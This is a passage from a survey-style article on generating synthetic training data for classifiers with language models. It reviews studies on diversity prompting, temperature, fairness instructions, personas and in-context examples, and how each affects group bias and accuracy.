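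They also tried optimising the prompt automatically. A language model criticised each batch and proposed new prompts, and the program kept the prompt whose texts differed most from each other. The scores below are weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes, weighted by class size.

| Task | One text per prompt | Twenty per prompt | Twenty, with the prompt optimised for diversity | Human data |
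|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-related or not | 32.5 | 76.3 | 71.8 | 68.5 |
| Quality requirement or not | 43.0 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Functional or not | 36.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Type of defect (six classes) | 41.4 | 52.6 | 44.8 | 37.2 |

Asking for twenty texts raised the score on every task, by 6 to 43.8 points. It also made the texts 22% to 28% less similar in meaning. Both versions used the same attributes, so varying them was not enough to prevent repetition.

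The gains were large partly because the starting point was very weak. On the three two-class tasks, the classifiers trained on single texts scored below 50, so they had learned little. The generated data beat human data on defects partly because there were only 131 human examples, split unevenly among six classes. El-Hajjami and Salinesi used one small generator, and a stronger one might gain less.

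The optimised prompts reduced repeated phrases on all four tasks, but the classifier got worse on two of them. This is a reason not to treat diversity as the goal, since texts can differ in ways that are unrelated to the label or that make it wrong.

The study did not measure group bias. Showing a model its earlier answers can make its choices more even. *B-score* found that this did more than a high temperature to reduce GPT-4o's tendency to repeat one answer. However, that study tested choices such as picking a random digit, and the results may differ for a list of invented tenants.

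### Verbalized sampling

In the standard prompt of *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model to sample five responses from the full range of possible answers and to state the probability of each. In a variant, they ask only for responses with a probability below 0.10, which produces more unusual texts.

The idea is based on the explanation that post-training makes models repetitive because companies train them on human judgements of which answer is better, and people tend to prefer familiar-sounding text. Zhang and colleagues tested for this preference on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The answer that was more typical according to a base model was more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating.

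They then worked out what training on such ratings does. When several answers are equally good, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's raised to a power:

p(trained) ∝ p(base)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the preference for typical text, and β is how strongly training holds the model close to the base model. The effect is the same as setting the temperature to 1/γ, which is below 1 because γ is greater than 1. If a base model makes a character a woman 66% of the time and γ is 2, the trained model does so 79% of the time.

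On this account, a request for one text returns the most typical text, and a request for a list returns several different texts that all count equally. A request for texts with probabilities can recover something closer to the base model's distribution. When asked for US states in this way, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

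In creative writing, verbalized sampling made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as single requests did. The researchers also tested it on training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths questions per method, another model solved them, and three small Qwen models trained on the results. Their average accuracy on three maths tests was:

| Training questions | Average accuracy |
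|---|---|
| None | 32.8% |
| One question per request | 30.6% |
| Five per request | 34.3% |
| Five per request, with probabilities | 36.1% |
| The same, continued over several turns | 37.5% |

Training on questions written one at a time made the models perform worse than they had before training. About two-thirds of the improvement from 30.6% to 36.1% came from asking for five questions at once, and the rest came from asking for probabilities.

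That extra benefit may not be reliable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions that have many correct ones. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct ones with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling (93.8% compared with 92.4%). A developer might therefore start with the plain request, which is simpler.

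Zhang and colleagues tested diversity, accuracy and safety, but not group bias. Their method is meant to recover the spread that the model learned in pre-training, which can also be skewed, as it was in the base version of OLMo 3. A plain list differs because each item counts equally, however common it is in reality. Neither method is designed to meet a developer's target, so developers still need attributed prompts for that.

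### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied texts, but it has improved accuracy less than better prompts have. Yu and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 1.5 and 2.0 on the news task. With class-conditional prompts, accuracy rose from 76.00% at 1.0 to 76.78% at 1.5 and 76.55% at 2.0. (The first figure is 75.47% in the paper's main results.) With attributed prompts, accuracy was almost unchanged at 1.5 and fell by nearly two points at 2.0. *BARE* (2025) likewise found that tuning the temperature usually brought small gains compared with its own method, which uses base models.

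More variety can also mean more wrong labels, as it did with ZeroGen. In *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023) generated data for eight classification tasks with GPT-3 at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3. Higher temperatures made the texts more diverse and the classifiers somewhat more accurate, but more of the texts didn't match their labels. A second technique, which made the generator less likely to reuse its most frequent words, led to even more mismatches.

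Correcting the labels recovered much of the loss. When Chung and colleagues used both techniques and then replaced every wrong label, the classifiers' accuracy rose by 14.4 points. Removing texts that fitted none of the classes didn't help. A developer who raises the temperature should therefore plan to check labels. Longer training may also be necessary. In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025), a classifier trained on texts generated at a temperature of 1.2 needed extra rounds of training before it did better than those trained on less varied texts.

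Chung and colleagues did not measure group bias, but several studies of generated text have, with mixed results. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B's pronoun choices followed gender stereotypes less closely at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0.3, but only when the prompt gave no earlier context. The change seemed to reflect more random answers overall. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that temperature affected the severity of bias in generated programs, while which groups a program favoured depended on the model.

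Raising the temperature also doesn't reliably make the portrayal of a group less uniform, as *Large language models that replace human participants* found with GPT-4. The format of the conversation may be part of the cause. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's messages from the model's narrow the range of what a model writes, even at high temperatures.

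A smaller gap between groups can be misleading. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (2022) measured how often GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two early open models, wrote negatively about different groups. The gaps narrowed when the researchers raised the temperature or let the models choose less likely words, but only because the models wrote more negatively about the group they had favoured. When GPT-Neo could choose from a wider set of words, the share of its texts about Christians that were negative rose from 14.2% to 34.9%, while the share for atheists rose from 37.6% to 45.5%.

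## Asking for fairness and assigning personas

An attributed prompt controls only the features that the developer lists. To influence the others, the developer can add a general instruction, such as "avoid stereotypes", or a persona, which describes the supposed writer or the person the text is about.

### Telling the generator to avoid stereotypes

In *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024) asked four models to invent characters for an educational game. The prompt gave only a first name for each character. The 400 names included ten for each combination of 20 ethnicities and two genders. The models filled in details such as age, occupation, hobbies, height and religion. The prompt asked for an unbiased dataset without clichés, and told the model to treat all names the same and avoid stereotypes.

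Each model wrote three profiles per name, or 1,200 in total. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 70% of the profiles to predict the character's group from the other details, then tested it on the rest. If the models had treated all names the same, the classifier would have done no better than chance.

| Model | Gender recovered (chance 50%) | Ethnicity recovered (chance 5%) | Both recovered (chance 2.5%) |
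|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 83.3% | 30.6% | 18.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.9% | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.9% | 36.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 38.6% | 33.3% |

The instruction did not remove the differences between groups. It may have reduced them, but we can't tell, because the study had no comparison run without the instruction. The ethnicity figures may be slightly too high. The researchers don't describe keeping the three profiles for each name together when they split the data, so the classifier could have recognised details tied to a particular name rather than to the whole group.

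Siddique and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that larger models stereotype more, because the four models they tested come from three companies and differ in much more than size.

### What recoverability proves

If a classifier can recover the group, the profiles differ between groups. Whether those differences are harmful stereotypes depends on what they are. Height was the most useful clue to gender for all four models, but men are taller on average, so accurate profiles would reveal gender too. Even without height, the classifier still got the gender right 79% to 84% of the time.

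Religion was the best clue to ethnicity. Llama's profiles linked Indian names with Hinduism and Thai names with Buddhism. Most people in India are Hindus, so part of this link is accurate. The profiles are skewed only if they exaggerate it, and the study did not compare them with population figures.

Other clues look more like stereotypes. The occupations that best distinguished the groups in Llama's profiles included nurse for African women, engineer for Arab men and software engineer for Korean men. Removing occupation changed the accuracy for gender by less than one point, but this doesn't show that the occupations are neutral, because the remaining details could make up for the missing clue.

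The accuracy on human texts of the same kind is often a fairer standard than chance, since *Bias in Bios* found that even human-written biographies reveal gender without names and pronouns. For texts in which people describe themselves, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter standard in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. They say a model should not make groups distinguishable by race or gender alone, because there is little evidence that people's own descriptions differ in this way.

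A classifier gives no weight to a detail that is equally common in every class, so it also matters whether the revealing details correlate with a label. The developer should therefore repeat the recovery test within each class and check which words the test relies on.

### Results with and without an instruction

Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, compared the answers of seven open models, widely used in early 2024, with and without a safety system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's request. They gave the models about 2,000 unfinished questions, such as "Why are" followed by the name of a group.

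With the instruction, five of the seven models scored higher on regard, which measures how positively their text portrayed the groups. The other two got worse, with toxic answers rising from 162 to 222 for Falcon and from 12 to 60 for Sailor.

Llama-2's regard score improved the most, from 29 to 81. However, its refusal rate also rose, from 71.6% to 98.7%, by a count of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Much of the improvement may be polite refusals, which are useless as training data. By that count, fewer than 30 of the roughly 2,000 answers were not refusals. A second method of detecting refusals found a fall, from 71.9% to 51.3%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Mistral's regard score nearly doubled while its refusals fell, so an instruction can improve the tone without making the model refuse more often.

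These questions encouraged stereotyped answers, unlike a request for a biography or a repair message. Even so, the results are a reason to test an instruction on a small batch first and to count both refusals and stereotypes.

In 2022, Borchers, Gala and colleagues reported in *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter!* that prompts encouraging diversity did not significantly reduce bias in job advertisements written by GPT-3, or make them more realistic. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on real advertisements, especially ones with little bias, could do both.

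### Fairness rules for criminal justice records

A developer can also put a formal definition of fairness in the prompt. *Mitigating and Assessing Bias and Fairness* (Subah, 2024), a Cambridge master's thesis, tested this with GPT-4o. The model generated records in the style of COMPAS, a set of US criminal justice records that researchers use to predict whether a person will reoffend. In the real records, being African-American correlates with reoffending. The thesis compared a general prompt with six fairness prompts, then trained several kinds of classifier on the output.

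The fairness prompts often made the classifiers less accurate. Some of that loss may be misleading, because if the real records reflect biased policing, a classifier that departs from them will score worse even where it is fairer. Subah notes that matching synthetic data to a biased benchmark is difficult. The thesis is early evidence from one dataset and one model, but it is valuable because it measured the instruction's effect on a trained classifier.

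Such prompts may be hard to follow because of what the definitions require. One of the six, demographic parity, requires a statistical parity difference of zero, which is a property of a whole dataset, not of any single record. Equal opportunity requires a true positive rate gap of zero, which depends on a classifier that does not exist yet when the generator writes the records.

Fairness through unawareness, or ignoring the sensitive attribute, is easy to follow but does not remove proxies for that attribute. Attributed prompts control the shares of groups and labels more dependably than any of these instructions.

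The four models Siddique and colleagues tested, the seven open models, GPT-3 and the thesis's GPT-4o all date from 2024 or earlier. Results from these models are weak evidence of how a 2026 generator would behave, since it may follow the same instruction better or overdo it.

### Overcorrection

An instruction that works can push the data past the target. In the invented example of nurses and surgeons, suppose the developer tells the generator to defy gender stereotypes, and it makes 40% of the nurses and 70% of the surgeons women. "He" then appears in 60% of the nurses' biographies and 30% of the surgeons', so it is twice as common for nurses. In the human-written biographies, it was 7.5 times as common for surgeons.

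The developer then tests a short biography of a male surgeon. Apart from the pronoun, it favours "surgeon" by 1.5 to 1:

odds of "nurse" to "surgeon" = 2 × 1/1.5 = 1.33

The classifier labels him a nurse, though a classifier trained on the human biographies would have labeled him correctly. The instruction has moved the errors from women surgeons to men.

Overcorrection is a particular risk with models that already lean away from the stereotype. GPT-4o-mini favored women in the hiring test before it was trained on any synthetic data, and women made up most of the chefs in the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues audited. An instruction to include more women would make either skew worse. The developer should first count how often each group appears, and ask for more of one group only where the counts show too few.

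A general instruction can also erase differences that the classifier needs. "Treat all patients the same" is a reasonable rule for the tone of a medical record, but harmful if it leads the generator to write about men with pre-eclampsia.

### Ways to name a group

A persona prompt avoids the vagueness of "be fair" because it states who should appear. It also forces the developer to decide how to describe that person. Lutz and colleagues compared nine ways of doing so on five open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They combined three ways of naming the group with three formats:

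- The prompt gave a surname and title ("Ms. Garcia"), a plain description ("a Hispanic woman") or a form-like description ("a person of gender female").
- It told the model that it was the person, asked it to think of such a person, or presented an interview in which the person had already answered questions about their background.

The models then wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 groups, defined by race or ethnicity and gender. The researchers counted marked words, which are significantly more common in texts about one group than in texts about a reference group (White people for race, men for gender). These included "resilience" and "strength" for Black personas, "faith" for Middle Eastern ones, and "identity" and "gender" for nonbinary ones. Some models also switched to Spanish, although every prompt was in English. Up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas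 were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for other ethnic groups.

Surnames and the interview format reduced both the number of marked words and the disparities in that number between groups in all five models. On other measures, such as how varied the texts were within a group, these prompts reduced disparities consistently for the two OLMo models, but results for the Llama and Gemma models were mixed. Larger models did not do better. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was the best of the five, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama was among the worst.

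A text can have few marked words because it portrays the person well or because the model missed the person's identity. The model is more likely to miss the identity when a surname signals it. For example, the models sometimes placed people in France when their surnames were common among Black Americans, including a Mr. Jeanbaptiste from Paris.

A separate test with opinion surveys helps separate these explanations, since real groups differ in their opinions. The researchers measured the distance between a persona's answers and those of the real group, where lower is better and random answers score 0.25. For the best model, the distance was about 0.14 with surnames in every format. With explicit descriptions, it was also 0.14 in the two ordinary formats but 0.12 in the interview format. The interview format therefore seems to improve the portrayal itself, while surnames may partly just weaken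 the signal.

Neither result comes from a trained classifier. In the bias inheritance study by Li and colleagues, a prompt that gave only a person's name was among the most harmful in the gender tasks, though the texts it produced may also have had mismatched labels. A developer who uses names should check a sample of the texts to see whether they fit the intended group.

### Persona collapse

Even when each persona is believable, a large set of them can be much less varied than the same number of people. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this persona collapse. They wrote 1,144 profiles with 26 attributes each, including age, country, politics, hobbies and personality. They then had eight models answer a 44-question personality test in the role of each profile, and compared the answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

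Each set of 44 answers is a point in a space with 44 dimensions. The first measure, coverage, draws a neighbourhood around each real person, reaching as far as that person's *k*-th nearest fellow human:

coverage = people with at least one persona in their neighbourhood / all people

Coverage can be high even if most personas crowd into a few clumps. The researchers therefore also measured uniformity with the Hopkins statistic. It compares the distance d from random points to the nearest persona with the distance from personas to their nearest neighbour:

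H = Σ d(random points) / [Σ d(random points) + Σ d(personas)]

If the personas are scattered at random, the two sums are similar and H is about 0.5. If they form tight clumps, most random points fall in the empty space between them, and H approaches 1.

The last measure, complexity, estimates the number of independent directions in which the answers vary around each point. If every answer depended only on how outgoing a persona was, the personas would lie along a line and the complexity would be 1.

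| Population | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (the same Llama, further trained for role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (a role-play model) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model matched the human population on all three measures. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers were evenly spread and highly complex, but hardly any resembled those of real people, so one measure is not enough to judge a model. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage and complexity only a little and increased clumping. Extra training for role-play made coverage worse in both model families tested.

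Models that followed the profiles closely also exaggerated them. Cohen's d measures the distance between two groups' averages in standard deviations. For Qwen3-32B, the average d between personas assigned high and low levels of a trait was 13.7. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between ordinary human groups. The comparison is not quite fair, because their personas were high or low on the trait by design. But even the top and bottom thirds of people whose scores follow a bell curve would differ by a d of only about 4.

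The clumping may also come partly from the profiles, which set each personality trait only at low, neutral or high. Collapse also depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B had the narrowest range of answers on the personality test but the widest on a set of 131 moral dilemmas. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for every persona on 17 of those dilemmas.

The test most relevant to developers of training data had the personas introduce themselves in free text. On average, 89% of the introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. A developer who adds "working-class" to half the prompts therefore can't assume that half the texts will reflect it. Leaving out social class isn't an error in itself, since people don't usually mention theirs either. The study covered mostly open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, none of them from the GPT,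 Claude or Gemini families, and didn't include training a classifier on the texts.

### Personas chosen for coverage

*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a remedy for the same problem. The researchers argue that asking a model for "diverse" people produces clusters of typical ones, so they optimised a program that writes the personas. The program first chooses each persona's position on axes relevant to the task, such as budget or diet for users of a food delivery app. It then has a language model expand each position into a full description.

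To improve the program, another language model repeatedly rewrote its code over 500 rounds. In each round, the personas answered questionnaires, and the search kept the versions whose answers were most spread out. The researchers then compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real people who had taken a personality test that the search had never used:

| Source of the personas | Share of the human range covered |
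|---|---|
| Optimised program | 62.9% |
| Program that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote for diversity | 54.1% |
| Published personas based on US population statistics | 51.5% |
| Names only | 28.1% |

These percentages can't be compared with the coverage figures above, which come from different people and a different number of personas. The optimised program did best in the table. Of its personas, 98% stayed within the human range, but they did not cover more than a third of that range.

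The personas' free-text responses also differed. In a scene about a car crash caused by a distracted driver, ordinary personas stayed polite and cooperative, while some from the optimised program lost their temper. A classifier of complaints or abuse trained on the ordinary personas' responses would learn from unusually courteous people.

The method deliberately includes a larger share of rare types than a real population has. Paglieri and colleagues suggest resampling afterwards to match a target, which is possible only if the rare types are already included. A developer can use the basic idea without the search. For the repair requests, a program could randomly choose how fluent, worried and direct each tenant is, using a scale rather than two or three labels, and check that the messages reflect these traits. It still needs to be tested whether this makes a classifier fairer, because the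 researchers measured the variety of the personas but did not train a classifier on the personas' texts.

### Hate speech from 2,285 personas

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, trained classifiers on persona-based data to detect hate speech against more of the groups it targets. They started with 457,000 personas, some from a public collection and others that GPT-4o inferred from hateful posts on the forum 4chan. They selected 2,285 of these, mostly by repeatedly adding the persona least similar to those already chosen.

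Eight generators generated short monologues in which each persona expressed a positive or a negative view of each of 34 identity groups. This produced 791,283 usable texts. Six automatic judges then classified each text, and it was labeled "hate" if at least four of them classified it as hate speech.

Every group had the same personas and the same mix of positive and negative prompts, but the judges labelled 27.0% of the texts about Jews as hate, 22.8% of those about Muslims, 4.5% of those about men and 3.5% of those about atheists. A detector trained on all the texts could have learned to treat the word "Jews" as evidence of hate. The rates alone don't show whether the generators wrote more hatefully about some groups or the judges were quicker to see hate in texts about them.

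The researchers removed this skew through sampling rather than prompting. For each group, they took equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, up to 1,000 of each, with fewer for groups that lacked enough hateful ones. In the resulting 67,452 texts, a group's name does not predict the label.

To see how this affected individual groups, they trained a small Qwen model and tested it on 12 groups for which it had done badly. The scores are F1, which combines the share of hateful texts the detector catches with the share of texts it flags that are actually hateful.

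| Target of the hate speech | Before training | After about 2,000 texts on that group | After all 67,452 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| People with physical disabilities | 9.8 | 57.0 | 75.5 |
| Gay people | 18.6 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| Asian people | 29.2 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Men | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
| Average of the 12 groups | 28.1 | 55.6 | 79.9 |

Detection improved for all 12 groups, and the gap between the best and worst shrank from 29.5 to 20.8 points. Training on the full dataset always worked better than training on texts about a single group, but the full dataset was also more than 30 times larger, so this comparison does not prove that breadth helped. A better-controlled experiment with another model provides evidence that it does. With 10,000 training texts in each case, five groups and one generator gave an average F1 of 72.4. Using all 34 groups raised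 it to 74.7, and using all eight generators with the original five groups raised it to 76.4.

The results by group come from a machine-written test set, which may overstate how well a detector trained on machine-written texts performs. On human-written tests, the benefit depended on which model was trained. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, raised its average score on three such benchmarks from 68.2 to 75.9. Of two existing hate speech detectors, LFTW-RoBERTa stayed at 73.8 and Cardiff-RoBERTa fell from 77.1 to 76.3. The two detectors' overall averages rose only because they improved on the machine-written benchmark.

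It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the personas. Zhang and colleagues found that persona prompts produced more varied texts than direct requests did, and that GPT-4o-mini refused 29.5% of persona prompts and 96.2% of direct ones. But the persona prompts also presented the task as fiction, which may explain much of the drop in refusals. The detector experiments varied the number of groups and generators but used personas in every version. Training a detector on an equally large and balanced set written without personas would show how much the personas contributed.

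### The results side by side

| Prompt | What changed | What remained | Classifier trained on the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid stereotypes" in character profiles (Siddique and colleagues) | Unknown, as every prompt had the instruction | Gender recoverable in 83.3% to 93.9% of cases | Only to recover the group |
| Encouraging diversity in job advertisements (Borchers and colleagues) | No significant change | Bias and lack of realism | No |
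| Safety system prompt (Leidinger and Rogers) | More positive portrayals from five of seven models | Large increases in toxic answers from two models; many refusals from Llama-2 | No |
| Formal fairness rules (Subah) | Less bias in some cases | Often lower accuracy | Yes, several kinds |
| Surnames or interview format (Lutz and colleagues) | Fewer marked words in all five models | Mixed effects on other disparities | No |
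| Profiles with 26 attributes (Xiao and colleagues) | Personas differed on the traits assigned to them | Clumped or unrealistic populations; age and class often missing | No |
| Personas optimised for coverage (Paglieri and colleagues) | 62.9% of the human range covered, up from 54.1% | More than a third of the range missing | No |
| 2,285 personas and 34 groups, balanced afterwards (Zhang and colleagues) | Better detection for all 12 weak groups | A gap of 20.8 points between groups; effect of the personas unknown | Yes |

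## Human-written prompts, examples and data

When a developer asks for fairness or assigns a persona, the generator still fills in the text from its own associations. People can add missing knowledge by writing the prompt, choosing the attributes to vary, supplying in-context examples, or correcting the output. Discussions of "human-written" data often don't distinguish between these four methods.

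### What people can add

| Human contribution | What it can add | Whose knowledge it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the prompt | A precise definition of each class, including the hard cases | Usually the developer's |
| Choosing attributes | Features and values that matter in practice | The developer's or a subject expert's |
| Supplying examples | Wording, mistakes and details that nobody thought to describe | That of the people who wrote the texts and whoever selected them |
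| Correcting the output | A judgement on whether a text is realistic and has the right label | The reviewers' |

A repairs manager at the housing association knows that a broken boiler is urgent for a family with a newborn and routine in an empty flat, and can say so in the prompt. But the manager may not know how tenants describe damp. A real message in which a tenant writes that "the wall is sweating" gives the generator a phrase that no definition or list of attributes would have contained.

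People add less of their own when they only choose from the generator's suggestions. In the 2023 study of attributed prompts, ChatGPT proposed the attributes and the researchers selected among them, so most of the ideas were still the model's. Reviewers can correct a wrong label, but they may not notice that a whole type of request is missing, because they see only what the generator wrote.

Human wording is especially useful where a model avoids certain language. Kath and colleagues describe a project in which language models wrote explanations of toxic posts and often left out the offensive expressions that a classifier needed to learn. The project's researchers fixed this by rewriting the prompts and comparing the results with human-written explanations.

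### How examples steer the generator

Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, describe the generator's output as a mixture of its own tendencies and the examples in the prompt:

D_G ≈ (1 − αₖ) × D₀ + αₖ × Φ(D_P)

Each D is a distribution, which describes how often each kind of record occurs. D_G is the distribution of the generated records. D₀ is the model's prior, the distribution it generates from the same prompt without examples. D_P is the distribution of the k examples in the prompt, and Φ represents how the model turns that distribution into new records, which may not match it exactly. The weight αₖ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the examples influence the output.

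Suppose that only 2% of the housing association's generated requests sound like those of second-language writers, who send a third of the real ones. The developer adds examples, 10% of them from second-language writers. If αₖ is 0.7 and Φ leaves the proportions unchanged, second-language writers' share of the output is:

0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%

If second-language writers write a third of the examples, their share of the output rises to about 24%. For their share to reach a third, they would have to write about 47% of the examples. With a weaker αₖ of 0.3, their share would reach only 31.4% even if they wrote every example in the prompt.

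The formula is a way of thinking about examples, not a measured law. Recasens and colleagues base it on theories that treat learning from a prompt as updating a prior belief with new evidence. They measured how far the output moved when they changed the examples, but they did not estimate αₖ.

### Skewed examples produce skewed records

Recasens and colleagues used four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to generate US census records. Each prompt contained 20, 40, 60 or 80 example records, and the researchers varied the share of Black people among them. In every model, the share of Black people in the output rose roughly in line with their share of the examples. The output matched the examples more closely when the prompt contained more of them.

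The models also reproduced association skew in their examples. In one experiment, the prompt asked for equal numbers of men and women. Half the men in the examples had high incomes, and the researchers varied the share of women who did. The incomes of the generated women followed those in the examples. The largest model, Qwen-70B, matched the change most closely and kept the men's incomes steady, whereas the smallest, Mistral-7B, changed the men's incomes too. A more capable generator may therefore reproduce a skew in its examples more precisely.

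Some patterns appeared only when the researchers looked at race and gender together. In their examples, they gave high incomes more often to Black women and white men than to white women and Black men. Granite-8B, an IBM model, reproduced this pattern. An audit that counted incomes separately by race and by gender could miss it, because the differences partly cancel out.

The researchers also gave the models 80 unaltered real records from datasets on court cases and health. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 5,000 generated records and tested it on real ones. The table shows the gap between two groups, in percentage points, in how often a label occurs. For the court records, the label is "reoffended" and the groups are African-American defendants and all others. For the diabetes records, the label is "diabetes" and the groups are people aged 21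 to 30 and everyone else.

| Training records | Court: gap in the records | Court: gap in the classifier's decisions | Diabetes: gap in the records | Diabetes: gap in the classifier's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 13 | – | 29 |
| Granite-8B | 13 | 12 | 21 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 | 5 | 25 | 19 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 14 | 23 | 33 | 27 |
| Qwen-70B | 51 | 34 | 70 | 37 |

Qwen-70B greatly exaggerated both gaps even when its prompts included real examples. An unlucky choice of examples is unlikely to explain this. In 95% of 1,000 random sets of 80 real court records, the gap ranged from about 35 points in the same direction to about 11 points in the opposite one. Qwen's gap of 51 points lies well outside that range, which suggests that the model's own associations contributed. The exaggeration was not apparent from classifier performance. The classifier trained on Qwen's court records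 had a macro F1 of 0.56, while the other three scored between 0.52 and 0.59.

The same range shows that a sample as small as eighty randomly chosen real records can exaggerate a difference between groups almost threefold, or reverse it.

These experiments used tables, in which race, sex or age has its own column. In ordinary text, a writer's demographic group usually shows only through wording and details, so examples might influence the generator less strongly or less predictably.

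### Correcting the examples

Recasens and colleagues also found that someone who controls part of a prompt can skew the output on purpose without noticeably reducing the classifier's accuracy. They tested five corrections, but only on prompts they had deliberately skewed, so the results may differ for an ordinary sample. The table shows the classifier's absolute statistical parity difference on the court records after each correction, in percentage points.

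| Correction | Granite-8B | Mixtral-8x7B | Qwen-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 27 | 43 |
| Use a smaller random set of examples | 16 | 20 | 39 |
| Use equal numbers from each group | 25 | 15 | 41 |
| Remove examples until the groups have nearly equal label rates | 12 | 14 | 36 |
| Remove the examples most strongly correlated with the group | 18 | 26 | 42 |
| Tell the model to balance the labels across groups | 14 | 13 | 5 |

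Equalising the label rates was the most dependable of the four ways of selecting examples. The instruction worked best for Qwen but made the data much less useful, with the classifier's macro F1 at 0.39, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 for the other corrections. On the census records, the instruction increased Mixtral's gap from 17 points to 20.

No correction controlled every measure of fairness. Equalising the label rates in Qwen's census examples cut the classifier's statistical parity difference from 12 points to 1, but its true positive rate gap rose from 9 points to 36.

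Equal group counts hardly helped Qwen on the court records. Recasens and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to the model's prior and to correlations among several features at once, which equal counts can leave in place. For example, the housing association could use equal numbers of messages from first-language and second-language writers. If all the second-language writers reported minor faults in short messages, the generator could still learn to associate short, hesitant messages with the "routine" label.

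### Real examples help most on subjective tasks

*Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of generation with and without real examples. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 3,000 texts per class for ten tasks. In one version, the prompt described only the setting, the class and the style. In the other, it also included a few labelled human texts, drawn at random for each request from 10% of the original training data.

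They wanted to know whether synthetic data work less well when the right label is a matter of opinion. To rank the tasks, they showed 54 crowd workers pairs of tasks and asked which was more objective. They then trained the small model BERT on each dataset and tested it on human texts. The table gives macro F1 for six of the ten tasks, with the more objective ones first.

| Task | Human data | Synthetic, no examples | Synthetic, with human examples |
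|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Film reviews | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Spam | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

On the four most objective tasks, synthetic data generated without examples lowered scores by an average of 5.5 points, and adding examples reduced the loss to about 4. On the six most subjective tasks, the average loss was 27.4 points without examples and about 11 with them. Human examples therefore help most when the label depends on how people use and interpret language. They did not close the gap on sarcasm, while on irony the synthetic data gave better results than the human data.

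Within each task, the classifiers trained on synthetic data also tended to do better on less subjective texts, those whose labels human annotators agreed on. If annotators from different groups disagree about what is offensive, for example, the classifier may be least reliable on the texts that matter most for fairness. However, Li and colleagues compared overall performance, not errors between groups.

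Each of their prompts contained only a few examples, but these changed between requests and came from a tenth of a full training set. A developer with only five labelled texts should expect a smaller benefit.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, but newer work also finds that real examples help. *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) selected varied real examples to include in prompts for generating chest X-ray reports. These reports were closer to real ones than reports generated without examples, and classifiers trained on them came closer to the accuracy of classifiers trained on real data. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites a study in which texts generated from simple prompts did not resemble real sarcasm, so the researchers proposed basing generated texts on real ones.

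*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* compared human and synthetic texts as in-context examples. Human examples worked consistently better, by about 2% in languages with plenty of digital text and 4% in languages with less. But the model used these examples to classify texts, not to write new ones. In a separate test, fine-tuning models on human or synthetic texts gave similar results with up to 100 texts. With 400, human texts were up to 5% better in the well-resourced languages and up to 10% better in the others. A developer with only a few dozen human texts may therefore get the most value from using them as examples and test data.

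### Curated examples about identity groups

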